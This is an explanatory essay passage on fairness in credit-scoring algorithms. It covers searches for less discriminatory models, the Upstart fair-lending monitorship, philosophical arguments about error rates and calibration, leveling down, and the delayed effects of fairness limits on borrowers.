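Finding the best alternative can be difficult. Suppose applicants of the same type have identical records, and the lender must approve or refuse all of them together. To remove the gap without losing profit, the lender must approve types whose effects on the gap cancel out. This is like picking numbers from a long list that add up to an exact target. Laufer and colleagues use that comparison to prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is *NP-complete*, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

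This defense gives a lender little protection, because Laufer and colleagues also prove that a lender can efficiently find a model whose gap is as close as it likes to the smallest possible. If the law counts only noticeable improvements, a lender whose model is close enough is safe from a plaintiff with a slightly better one. The proof assumes that the lender knows the true repayment rate of every type of applicant, but Laufer and colleagues cite other work that finds near-optimal models from ordinary training data.

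### When to stop

A lender that searches for a less discriminatory model by retraining at random can always train another, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers one. The lender first decides how much another model must reduce the gap, on average, to justify the cost of training it. It then keeps training models until it has high confidence that the expected reduction from the next one is below that threshold.

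The expected benefit of another model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After *t* models, the chance is at most

*p*<sub>t</sub> = 1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)<sup>−1/(*t* − 1)</sup>

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound holds at every *t* at once, so the lender can check it after each model and stop whenever it likes. The improvement can't be larger than the current gap, because the best possible gap is zero. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit on the expected benefit.

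Suppose the invented lender's best model has a gap of 10 percentage points, and the lender wants to be 95% confident. After 100 models, the chance that another model beats the best one is at most 7.4%, so training another would reduce the gap by at most 0.74 points on average. If the lender thinks training another model is worthwhile only for an average improvement of at least 0.1 points, it has to train nearly 1,000 models before it can stop. If it assumes that better models are rarer, a model that beats the best one would close at most half the gap on average, and the lender can stop after about 450.

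Hays and colleagues tested the stopping rule on census income records, employment records from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York, using three common types of model. Each search used 3,000 records so that they could treat the full dataset as the truth. The models' gaps frequently differed by about 20 percentage points, while their accuracy usually differed by less than five. The main exception was random forests trained on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap might reduce accuracy by about five points. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. The rule typically continued the search for tens of models too long, and sometimes longer, because it relies on so few assumptions about the next model.

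At these sizes, training extra models costs very little. The researchers estimate about $0.00004 per model, or four cents for 1,000 models. They expect training to cost more on real credit datasets, which can have millions of records. They also expect the models to differ less from one another, which would reduce the benefits of retraining.

The rule applies only to repeated runs of a training process the lender has fixed in advance. The lender can use it to judge whether more random retraining is pointless, but not whether a new data source or a different outcome to predict would help. Black and colleagues give an example from US tax audits, where predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether there was fraud, reduced the disparity without any new data.

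### How much accuracy a company must give up

Courts and regulators have variously said that an alternative must be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or just able to serve the same purpose. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, list three working standards that lenders use in practice:

- The alternative performs within one or two percentage points of the baseline.
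- Its performance falls within the margin of error for the baseline's.
- It performs worse than the baseline, but better than an earlier model that the lender used.

The reweighted model in the table is 78.5% accurate, which meets the two-point standard. It also meets the second standard, because with 2,000 test cases the 95% margin around the baseline's accuracy runs from 78.2% to 81.8%. If the lender's previous model was 77% accurate, the reweighted model meets all three. But it earns 10% less than the baseline, which may matter more to the lender than 1.5 points of accuracy. Among the lenders that Black, Bogen and colleagues studied, some measure performance by accuracy, some by how well the score separates good and bad borrowers, and some by estimated dollars lost.

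Several people whom Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed said that modelers often refused to give up any performance. One described modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure where the baseline scored 0.50. The same firms might let a model in use get 2.5% or 5% worse before retraining it. It's hard to see why a loss too small to justify retraining should be large enough to rule out a less discriminatory model. Business managers make the final decision, and they can keep the baseline and accept the legal risk.

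The best-documented dispute over this concerns Upstart, a US lending platform whose models use unconventional data such as a borrower's education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that using such data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four public reports.

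The monitor found no quantitative evidence that the model's inputs acted as close proxies for race or sex, but it found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants. It treated this gap as a reason to search for alternatives rather than as a violation, and tried different combinations of inputs and settings. An alternative also could not create a large new gap for another protected group or predict risk much less accurately for a protected group. In 2022 the monitor reported an alternative it thought was probably workable, but Upstart had already changed its model.

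Upstart accepted most of the monitor's recommendations, including one to search for alternatives whenever an impact ratio fell below 0.90. It planned to use what it called a more effective search method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing cost. The two sides never agreed on how well an alternative had to perform. Relman Colfax estimated the range in which the baseline's performance probably lay, and would accept any alternative whose performance fell inside it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. It argued that its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible, because the lenders and investors who supply its capital are very sensitive to accuracy.

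These methods can give opposite answers. The invented lender's reweighted model falls within the baseline's margin of error, so the monitor's method would accept it. But suppose the two models disagree on 160 of the 2,000 test applicants, and the baseline is right on 95 of those and the reweighted model on 65. If the models were equally accurate, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time, so a direct comparison would probably rule out the reweighted model.

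Upstart's statistical test is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, since it compares both on the same people. But the monitor was asking whether the difference would matter in practice, and a statistically clear difference can be too small to matter. A margin of error that comes from the size of the test sample, as in this example, is also a poor measure of practical importance, because a lender with less data would have a wider margin and would have to give up more accuracy. A limit in dollars would address the monitor's concern more directly, though the lender would have to justify the figure.

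Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that lenders will rarely adopt alternatives if these must perform exactly as well as the baseline. In its experience, the less discriminatory model usually performs at least slightly worse, because developers have tuned the baseline to do as well as possible on the same measure. This is less optimistic than the claim that an equally accurate alternative almost always exists. Both can be true if equally accurate alternatives exist but are hard to find, or if "equally" allows some tolerance. In either case, a duty to search will achieve little unless someone decides how much performance a company can be asked to give up.

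### How a search resembles a constraint

A company that searches while it is still developing its model is solving much the same problem as one with a built-in fairness limit. It looks for the model *h* that solves

minimize gap(*h*) subject to performance(*h*) ≥ performance(baseline) − tolerance

Under a hard fairness constraint, a company fixes the largest acceptable gap and minimizes the loss in performance, whereas in a search it fixes the largest acceptable loss and minimizes the gap. Fairness is then a soft constraint, which the company pursues as far as its tolerance for losses allows. That tolerance also implies a rate at which the company trades performance for fairness, even if nobody states it. Hays and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the point at which a company stopped searching to estimate what it was willing to spend on reducing the gap.

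Gillis and colleagues consider a rule that resembles a penalty even more closely. They derive it from consumer protection law, which bans practices whose harm to consumers outweighs their benefits. An alternative model might qualify if the gap shrinks by at least a set amount, such as one or four points, for every point of accuracy lost. In their simulation on German credit data, versions of this rule allowed models that nearly eliminated the gap but were about 4.5 points less accurate. A two-point tolerance would have excluded those models.

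Searches for less discriminatory models also use some of the same tools as fairness constraints. Gillis and colleagues generated many of their candidate models, including some of the most accurate, with Fairlearn, software for building fairness limits into models. Upstart's preferred search trains a second model to detect group differences and adjusts the first to reduce them.

The approaches differ most when no good alternatives remain. If the hypothetical lender had found nothing better than the model with one input removed, a hard limit of 0.8 would have forced it to keep narrowing the gap, whatever the consequences. Under a duty to search, it could have stopped at a ratio of 0.69 and kept a record of what it had tried.

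## Whether any statistical criterion is a moral requirement

A hard limit applies even when it leaves the lender and its borrowers worse off, and few moral rules are that strict. Justifying the limit on moral grounds would require showing that it resembles the rule against convicting innocent people, which holds even when a conviction would do some good. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) describes the philosophical debate so far as mostly negative, because few of the statistical criteria seem like they could be necessary for fairness and none is sufficient for it.

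### Side constraints and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished treating respect for rights as a goal from treating rights as *side constraints*. Someone whose goal is to keep the total number of violations low might frame an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill several people. A side constraint rules this out because it limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of fewer violations. Nozick's reason is that each person has only one life, and a benefit to other people doesn't make up for its loss.

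A hard constraint in a lender's software has the same structure, since the lender can't relax it to make more profit. But Nozick's constraints protect particular people, and it's hard to identify anyone whom an impact ratio protects. In the first city, the invented lender could reach a ratio of 0.8 by approving 240 of the 600 low scorers in group B. Any 240 would do, so none of them has a claim to a loan. The lender could also reach 0.8 by refusing 300 high scorers in group A, which would help nobody in group B, so it would be odd to say that the ratio protects a right held by that group's members.

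Equal error rates don't give individuals equal chances, though they look more personal because they concern people who would repay. In the second city, the lender approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. But no applicant has an 80% chance of approval, because the lender approves everyone above its threshold and no one else. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, make a similar point against the philosopher Sune Holm, who derived criteria of this kind from a principle of fairness by John Broome. They argue that Broome's principle calls for equal chances for actual individuals, which equal group rates don't provide.

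An applicant might still have grounds to object to a rule that is stacked against people like her, even if she has none to object to the result. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) found conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to "envy freeness", a standard of individual welfare. They also show that statistical criteria and welfare are not connected this way in general, so anyone who defends a hard constraint on these grounds has to show that the conditions hold.

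### The dilemma

Suppose that fairness strictly requires both equal error rates and predictive parity. Then all of these statements seem to be true of the invented lender:

1. It ought to have equal error rates.
2. It ought to have predictive parity.
3. If it ought to do each of two things, it ought to do both.
4. If it ought to do something, it can do it.
5. It can't do both, because the groups' base rates differ and its predictions are imperfect.

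They can't all be true together, so at least one has to go.

The fifth follows from the theorems, but only if the lender keeps making loans. Side constraints mostly forbid things, so a person can usually obey any number of them by doing nothing. Similarly, a lender that refuses everyone has no unequal rates. For some practices, stopping altogether may be right. Long thinks the fairest policy is probably to abolish most pretrial detention. But abolishing loans would leave creditworthy people in both groups worse off.

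Someone could instead reject the fourth statement and accept that the lender is unfair whatever it does. According to Long, ProPublica's reporters took this view of COMPAS, which they called both fair and unfair. The view isn't absurd, since a person who makes two promises and can keep only one still owes somebody an apology. A lender in this position might similarly owe a second look to the creditworthy people it refuses. But the view doesn't help an engineer decide which criterion to build into the model.

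What a lender can do may also change over time. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller trace the conflict to imperfect prediction and unequal base rates. The lender could buy better data, and a government could reduce the inequality behind the base rates. If they have a duty to improve these conditions, they can start to meet it now, even if nobody can satisfy both criteria this year.

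Another response is to treat both criteria as reasons that a lender should weigh against each other and against everything else. This is plausible, but it gives up the moral case for a hard constraint, because a reason that can be outweighed should be modeled as a penalty instead. A legislature might still choose a hard limit for practical reasons, as it does with speed limits, even though no moral line separates 65 miles an hour from 66. The four-fifths figure is easier to defend on practical grounds than as a moral truth, since no theory of fairness implies 0.8 in particular.

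Long objects that weighing the criteria only postpones the hard question of how much each one counts. Weighing them also assumes that both count for something. Most of the philosophical debate is about the remaining possibility, that at least one of the first two statements is false.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, invented a prediction method that nobody could reasonably call unfair and checked which fairness criteria it fails. Each person in a population randomly receives a biased coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The method uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could do better, and this one does not use the room assignments.

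Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
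| Correct predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, since half the coins in each room land heads. Hedden tested eleven criteria and ruled out all but calibration as requirements of fairness. The predictor can't violate calibration here because each coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads.

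One fair case that fails a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require it. Hedden allows that a failed criterion may still be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. He also says that calibration might not be enough for fairness. In a variation of his coin example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. Calibrated scores must then depend on the room, so the predictor can't be both calibrated and blind to group membership. Hedden is inclined to give up blindness.

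### Whether people are like coins

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) argues that Hedden's example doesn't cover most real predictions, because there is a morally relevant difference between how we learn about coins and how we learn about people. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender can't watch the same person take out a thousand loans, so it looks at a thousand similar people who took out one each.

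Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of setting a driver's insurance premium. One model uses only her own driving record. The other learns from many drivers and charges her more if other people her age drive badly, which is not her fault. Several philosophers hold that people have a right to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can override it. If they are right, the second model needs a justification. Its benefits might provide one, but perhaps only if the harm from its mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and equal error rates might be what makes it proportionate. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion would make the harm proportionate, only that Hedden hasn't ruled out that one would.

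Their logic is sound, but Hedden has a second version of the example that is harder for them to answer. In this version, real people are assigned to the two rooms at random, and any algorithm with perfectly calibrated scores predicts whether they will default on loans. The scores now come from other people's histories. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. So using other people's data can't be enough to make equal error rates a requirement.

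In Hedden's example, a person's room did not affect her schooling or pay before she applied for a loan, as her race or sex may have done. Hedden acknowledges this difference but replies that he needs only one counterexample. One is enough to refute a criterion that is supposed to hold for every possible grouping. Someone could still think that fairness requires equal error rates for groups with a history of mistreatment, but they would need a separate argument.

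### A complaint about grades

Long argues against any such requirement with the example of a class that has two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In each section, one in five of the Bs the teacher gives should have been an A. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, 4 of them wrongly. So she gives a B to 10% of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 and 40% of those in Section 2.

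Filbert, who wrote an A paper in Section 2 but got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to be misgraded as he would have been in Section 1. According to Long, Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have judged his paper by the same standard there. A difference in error rates gives someone a complaint of unfairness only if it gives someone a reason to wish they were in the other group. If the teacher had graded Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly, Filbert should prefer Section 2, even though the teacher would still underrate 40% of the A papers there and only 15% of those in Section 1.

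Long also applies the criterion to a hypothetical program that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County have the higher recorded rearrest rate, so the program would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk to equalize false positive rates.

The argument about Filbert works because he could move to the other section with the same paper. A creditworthy woman in group B can't change groups and keep everything else the same. If she had been born into group A, she might have gone to a better school, earned more and had a record that gets a high score. In the first city the lender approves 90% of creditworthy people in group A and 60% in group B, so she may well have reason to wish she had been in group A. Long could answer that her complaint is against the schools and employers, because the lender judged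 everyone by one standard. That seems right about who caused the difference, but it leaves open whether the lender may act on it.

### Error rates as a reason to investigate

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends comparing error rates, but not as a strict requirement. She argues that calibration and predictive parity help a decision-maker know what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is mostly about how to treat people. A jury might, for example, convict a white defendant only if it has no reasonable doubt, but convict a Black defendant if he is more likely guilty than not. Such a jury accepts more wrongful convictions of Black defendants to avoid wrongful acquittals. Hellman thinks fairness requires a decision-maker to balance the two kinds of mistake the same way for each group, and she proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative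 rate across groups.

For the invented lender in the first city, that ratio is 4 to 1 in group A (40% and 10%) and 1 to 4 in group B (10% and 40%). The lender used the same threshold for everyone, so it weighed a bad loan against a lost customer the same way each time, even though the ratios make it look as if it gave only group A the benefit of the doubt. Hellman concedes that, because of inframarginality, a difference in the ratio doesn't prove that the decision-maker applied two standards.

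Hellman still thinks that a large difference gives a company two duties when it affects a group with a history of mistreatment. The company should spend more effort checking its data, since records about such groups are especially likely to be wrong. It should also hesitate before using accurate data that reflect an earlier wrong. If Black applicants left school early because their schools were bad, a company whose model marks them down for it uses one injustice to justify another, which she calls *compounding injustice*.

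This is the best answer to the question Filbert's case leaves open. A lender can do wrong by acting on an unfair difference it didn't cause. But this is a better reason to investigate, and perhaps to drop an input, than to limit error rates. Hellman suggests making mistakes less harmful or making predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting the model use race or sex.

### Whether calibration is a requirement

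Calibration passed Hedden's test, and Long argues for it. Miscalibrated scores, such as COMPAS scores for women and men, can lead a court to hold one group to a stricter standard without knowing it. Long considers this as unfair as deliberately setting a different threshold for that group.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on who uses the score. They count an act as unfair if it treats people worse because they belong to a socially significant group and acts of that kind leave the group worse off. In their first example, Ann and Bob choose films using scores meant to show how likely they are to enjoy each one. A viewer gains one point for watching a good film, loses one for watching a bad film, and watches anything that scores above 50%. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a viewer with calibrated scores gains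 a quarter of a point per recommendation on average. If the scores are calibrated for women only, Bob will watch some films he should have skipped and skip some he should have watched. Equal error rates wouldn't protect him, because the men's mistakes could be worse than the women's. If the women mistakenly watched films with a 40% chance of success and the men mistakenly watched films with a 10% chance, the men would lose four times as many points per mistake on average.

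In their second example, a judge uses risk scores to decide who gets parole, and the only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who wouldn't have reoffended. If the judge denies parole to the same share of men and women who wouldn't have reoffended, the average harm to these men and women is equal even if "high risk" means something different for each sex, so calibration isn't a requirement here.

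Loi and Heitz acknowledge that the judge's case depends on which people are included when harm is averaged. In the second city, the invented lender refuses 20% of creditworthy people in each group, so it treats the groups equally on their measure. But it wrongly refuses 12% of all applicants in group A and 8% in group B. Someone who thinks fairness means equal harm still has to decide which of these rates to equalize.

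Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that when hiring is done without software, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it's hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Hu disputes the usual argument for calibration, that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to Emily, a white woman aged 20. Of the white people with an 8, 80% have the outcome, as do 80% of the Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds with that score, so the score is calibrated by race and age. But only 67.5% of women with an 8 have the outcome, compared with 92.5% of men. Among white women aged 20, the figure is 70%. Calibration by race doesn't determine which of these numbers is Emily's chance. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and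 it has no generally accepted solution. Calibration for every possible group would solve it, but that would require a perfect predictor.

Under Hu's argument, a regulator could still require calibration for race and sex because people have suffered discrimination on those grounds, and a court misled by miscalibrated scores would still be doing something wrong. But Hu thinks a promise about averages for one's group is little comfort to an individual. Like the other criteria, calibration describes a group, and someone still has to explain what it gives each member.

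### Revised criteria

Another response to the dilemma is to rewrite the criteria so that they no longer conflict. Benjamin Eva, whose 2022 argument Hu discusses, proposes *base rate tracking*. He argues that a difference in how an algorithm treats two groups must match a real difference between them, so their average scores should differ by as much as their base rates do. The invented lender meets this criterion in the first city, where the groups' average scores, 80% and 60%, equal their base rates.

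Eva would apply his criterion only to groups that matter socially, and he accepts that errors within a group can cancel out. In one of his examples, a score of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 3.75% among young drivers and 2.5% among old ones, which is unfair to the old. Another score errs in favor of old drivers, and Eva concludes that the algorithm favors neither age group. Hu replies that an old driver with a good credit record gains nothing from an error that favors old drivers with bad ones.

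Base rate tracking doesn't remove the conflict either. Suppose that, in both groups, people who would repay have an average score of *y* and people who would default have an average score of *x*. The groups' average scores then differ by (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*y* − *x*), where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the base rates. When the base rates differ, this equals *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> only if *y* − *x* is 1, which means perfect prediction. The criterion is also too weak to rule out the redlining bank that scores people by ZIP code alone, because calibrated scores always track base rates.

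Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by replacing calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning. An imperfect predictor can satisfy both Spanning and equal error rates. The dilemma therefore depends on exactly how the requirements are stated, but this result doesn't show that fairness requires Spanning.

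Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, keeps equal error rates and predictive parity but changes which people are compared. He uses *matching*. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, describe this as building datasets in which the groups have similar characteristics. Suppose an auditor in the first city matches applicants by their records and compares 400 high scorers and 200 low scorers from each group. In each group's sample, the lender approves 82% of those who would repay (360 of 440) and 25% of those who would default (40 of 160), and 90% of the approved borrowers repay, so both criteria hold exactly.

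The auditor has left out 400 high scorers from group A and 400 low scorers from group B, and these people account for the whole gap. Whether that is reasonable depends on which characteristics she matched. The redlining bank passes if she matches its applicants by ZIP code but fails if she matches them by income and credit history. Matching resolves the mathematical conflict by making someone decide which differences between applicants a lender may hold against them. That is probably the right question to ask, but it is a moral one, and we can't answer it with a statistical test.

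### Whether the metrics are the wrong target

Supporters of *substantive* fairness think that no test of a single decision procedure can settle what fairness requires. A lender that looks only at its own scores and decisions takes the groups' different repayment rates as given, and so can't satisfy every fairness criterion at once. It may also pass its chosen test while making an existing inequality worse. On this view, people should ask why fewer members of one group can repay, and whether loans have to depend so heavily on predictions of repayment.

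Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton made a related criticism in 2020, using a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, while non-ideal theory is about what people should do in an unjust one. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that fairness metrics are a small-scale form of ideal theory. A developer assumes that some rate would be equal in a just world and then adjusts the model until it is equal in this one. This approach can hide how the inequality arose and who is responsible for fixing it, and may not help the people it is meant for.

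Even if all this is true, the lender still has 2,000 applications to answer and can't improve anyone's school first. Hedden, who also thinks the best remedy often lies outside the algorithm, compares the problem to a congestion charge. If the charge hurts poor drivers, a government can keep it and cut their taxes. But he admits that the people who build an algorithm often have no such power. He says its effects on a disadvantaged group may then give them good reason to change it, even if it is fair in itself.

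A reason of that kind depends on what happens to people, so a lender can't act on it by looking at the impact ratio alone. If the invented lender approves 240 more low scorers in group B, 96 will repay a loan they would not otherwise have had, and 144 will default. Whether that reduces the group's disadvantage depends on how much the loans help those who repay and how much default hurts those who don't, but the impact ratio is 0.8 either way.

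## Who gains and who loses when a fairness limit binds

A lender can reach an impact ratio of 0.8 without making any more loans to the group it approves less often. Suppose the invented lender offers its smaller loan, which earns $200 if repaid and loses $300 on a default. It approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, 80% of borrowers repay, so the lender makes $100,000.

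When applicants were spread evenly near the threshold, reaching 0.8 cost the lender the same whichever group's approvals it changed. Now suppose the 80 strongest refused applicants in group B each have a 50% chance of repaying, and the 100 weakest approved applicants in group A each have a 65% chance.

| | Approvals, A and B | Impact ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 600, 400 | 0.67 | $100,000 |
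| Approve 80 more in B | 600, 480 | 0.80 | $96,000 |
| Refuse 100 more in A | 500, 400 | 0.80 | $97,500 |

A lender can pass the fairness test either by refusing 100 people in group A or by making 80 loans in group B. A lender that wants to lose as little as possible will refuse the 100 people, 65 of whom would have repaid, and lend to nobody in group B, because making the 80 loans or combining the two methods would cost more.

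### Leveling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term *leveling down* for reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. The term comes from an old objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Someone who cared only about equality would have to consider it an improvement if a city closed all its public housing because it could not house everyone equally.

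Fairness limits can easily lead to leveling down because most require only that two rates be close, without specifying how high either should be. The developer then asks for the most accurate or profitable model that meets the limit. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy or profit the least, and both groups usually have some. So the software approves a few borderline cases in one group and refuses a few in the other.

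Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this happen in standard software. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses Agarwal and colleagues' method, on census records of who earned a high income. They imposed three criteria in turn, and each time the software raised the rate for the group that was behind and lowered it for the group that was ahead. A second toolkit did the same with men and women in German credit records. Developers can easily miss this because they usually report only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

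In these tests the group that was behind did gain something, but the other group's loss was unnecessary. On the census records, Mittelstadt and colleagues could give women the same rate of positive decisions as the standard method did without changing men's rate, and their model was more accurate. Men still had a higher rate than women. The researchers could also raise women's rate to match men's, but this lowered accuracy more.

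### Limits that rule it out

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing limits on gaps between groups with a minimum rate for every group. If the invented lender has to approve at least 48% of each group, refusing people in group A no longer helps it comply. It has to approve 80 more people in group B, which raises the cost of complying from $2,500 to $4,000 but ensures that the limit produces loans.

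A minimum on the true positive rate works the same way and may suit a medical test better. If a cancer screening program misses more cases among Black patients, it can comply with a limit on the gap partly by missing more cases among white patients, which would not help it meet a minimum. Paying the lender for each loan in group B, as in the planner's example, also gives it no reason to refuse anyone in group A.

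The drawback of a minimum is that somebody has to pick the number, and that number may not stay sensible. In a recession, fewer people in both groups can repay. A lender with a ratio limit can lend less to both groups, but one with a 48% minimum must keep approving people even if most of them will default.

Minimum rates also can't prevent losses when places are scarce. Suppose half the call centre's 400 applicants are women, and it interviews 24 men and 16 women. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it would have to interview about 22 men and 18 women. Two men would lose interviews and two women would gain them, so this is a transfer rather than the leveling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues object to.

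They also allow that real leveling down is sometimes justified. In Benton County, Oregon, officials facing a lawsuit over same-sex marriage stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the courts had settled the law. This helped no couple directly, but it put pressure on the state to extend marriage to everyone. A fairness limit in a lender's software is unlikely to create similar pressure, because the people refused never learn that the limit was the reason.

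### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

So far an extra loan in group B has counted as a gain for that group. But half of the 80 new borrowers would default, and a default damages a borrower's credit record. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of what happens to a group's credit scores after the lending decisions. A borrower's score rises by one amount if she repays and falls by another if she defaults, so if her chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is

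gain × *p* − drop × (1 − *p*)

In their simulation, the score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, so the expected change is positive only if the probability of repayment, *p*, is above two-thirds. The effect on the group's average score is the sum of the changes for everyone approved, divided by the size of the group.

The invented lender's current customers in group B repay 80% of the time and gain an average of 30 points, but each of the 80 extra loans lowers the borrower's expected score by 37.5 points. To approve 600 people in B, matching its approvals in A, the lender would have to lend to another 120 people, each with an assumed 20% chance of repaying.

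| Approvals in B | Impact ratio | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.67 | +12 points |
| 480 | 0.80 | +9 points |
| 600 | 1.00 | −3.6 points |

Liu and colleagues call the result at 480 approvals *relative harm*, because the group's average score still rises, but by less than if the lender had simply maximized its profit. They call the result at 600 *active harm*, because the average falls. They prove that a profit-maximizing lender never causes active harm if it only makes loans that are expected to raise the borrower's score. That condition seems realistic for many banks, which lose the whole amount on a default and earn only the interest on a repaid loan. The invented lender is not quite that strict, because it breaks even at 60% and its borrowers at 67%.

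"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested its model on the same 2003 credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, assuming a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned it, requiring equal selection rates lowered the Black group's average score, while maximizing profit and requiring equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered the group's average score. A bank with that much to lose refuses many people who would benefit from a loan, so a fairness limit has more room to help them.

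The lender's choice also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. The invented lender preferred to refuse people in A because the groups were equally large. If group A were nine times as big, the lender would have to refuse 900 people to reach 0.8, at a cost of $22,500, so it would approve the 80 people in B for $4,000 instead. Liu and colleagues prove a related result for exactly equal selection rates. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the closer the bank moves that group's approval rate to the majority's, and the greater the danger of lending too much. So leveling down is mostly a risk when the disadvantaged group is large, and overlending is mostly a risk when it is small.

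Equal opportunity is usually more cautious, but it can make the lender approve too few people in a disadvantaged group, fewer even than it would have approved without any limit. This can happen when the group has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. Liu and colleagues chose the gain of 75 and the drop of 150 for their simulation, and different values can change the conclusions. If a repaid loan raised a score by 150 points, the invented lender's 80 extra loans would do neither harm nor good on average. In the model, refusal has no effect on an applicant, and her score is the only measure of her well-being. But someone who borrows to repair the car she drives to work may be better off even if she later misses payments, and an applicant refused that loan may lose her job. The model also covers only one round of lending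 and assumes that the bank's information is right. If the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, a fairness limit is less likely to cause harm, because the bank should have made some of the extra loans anyway.

Liu and colleagues suggest choosing loans directly for their effect on borrowers when that effect can be predicted. The lender would accept a fixed loss of profit and choose the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most. The invented lender would make no additional loans in group B, because nobody it refuses there has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

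### When helping one group also helps the lender later

Borrowers who repay may come back as better customers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* whether this could make a fairer policy better for the lender too. Using the same credit data, they simulated 500,000 applicants who apply, have their scores updated, and apply again under the same thresholds. The simulated lender loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

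They compared two ideas of fairness. One reduces the difference between the groups' refusal rates. The other, named after the philosopher John Rawls, reduces the refusal rate of whichever group is refused more often, and it never lowers any group's approval rate. In both, a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much fairness counts relative to the lender's losses.

Under the Rawlsian version, when repayment raised scores by 75 points, for every weight below about 0.19 some higher weight would have been better in the second round for either fairness or the lender and at least as good for the other. At 0.19, the threshold for Black applicants fell from a score of about 655 to about 580, while the threshold for white applicants did not change. The 0.19 cutoff rose to 0.27 when repayment raised scores by 150 points and fell to 0.09 when it raised them by 37.5 points.

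Reducing the difference between groups worked less well. It also lowered the threshold for Black applicants, but it raised the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. White applicants were 88% of the population, and the loss from turning them away exceeded the gain. The lender's second-round losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. This is another reason to prefer raising the lower rate over reducing the difference.

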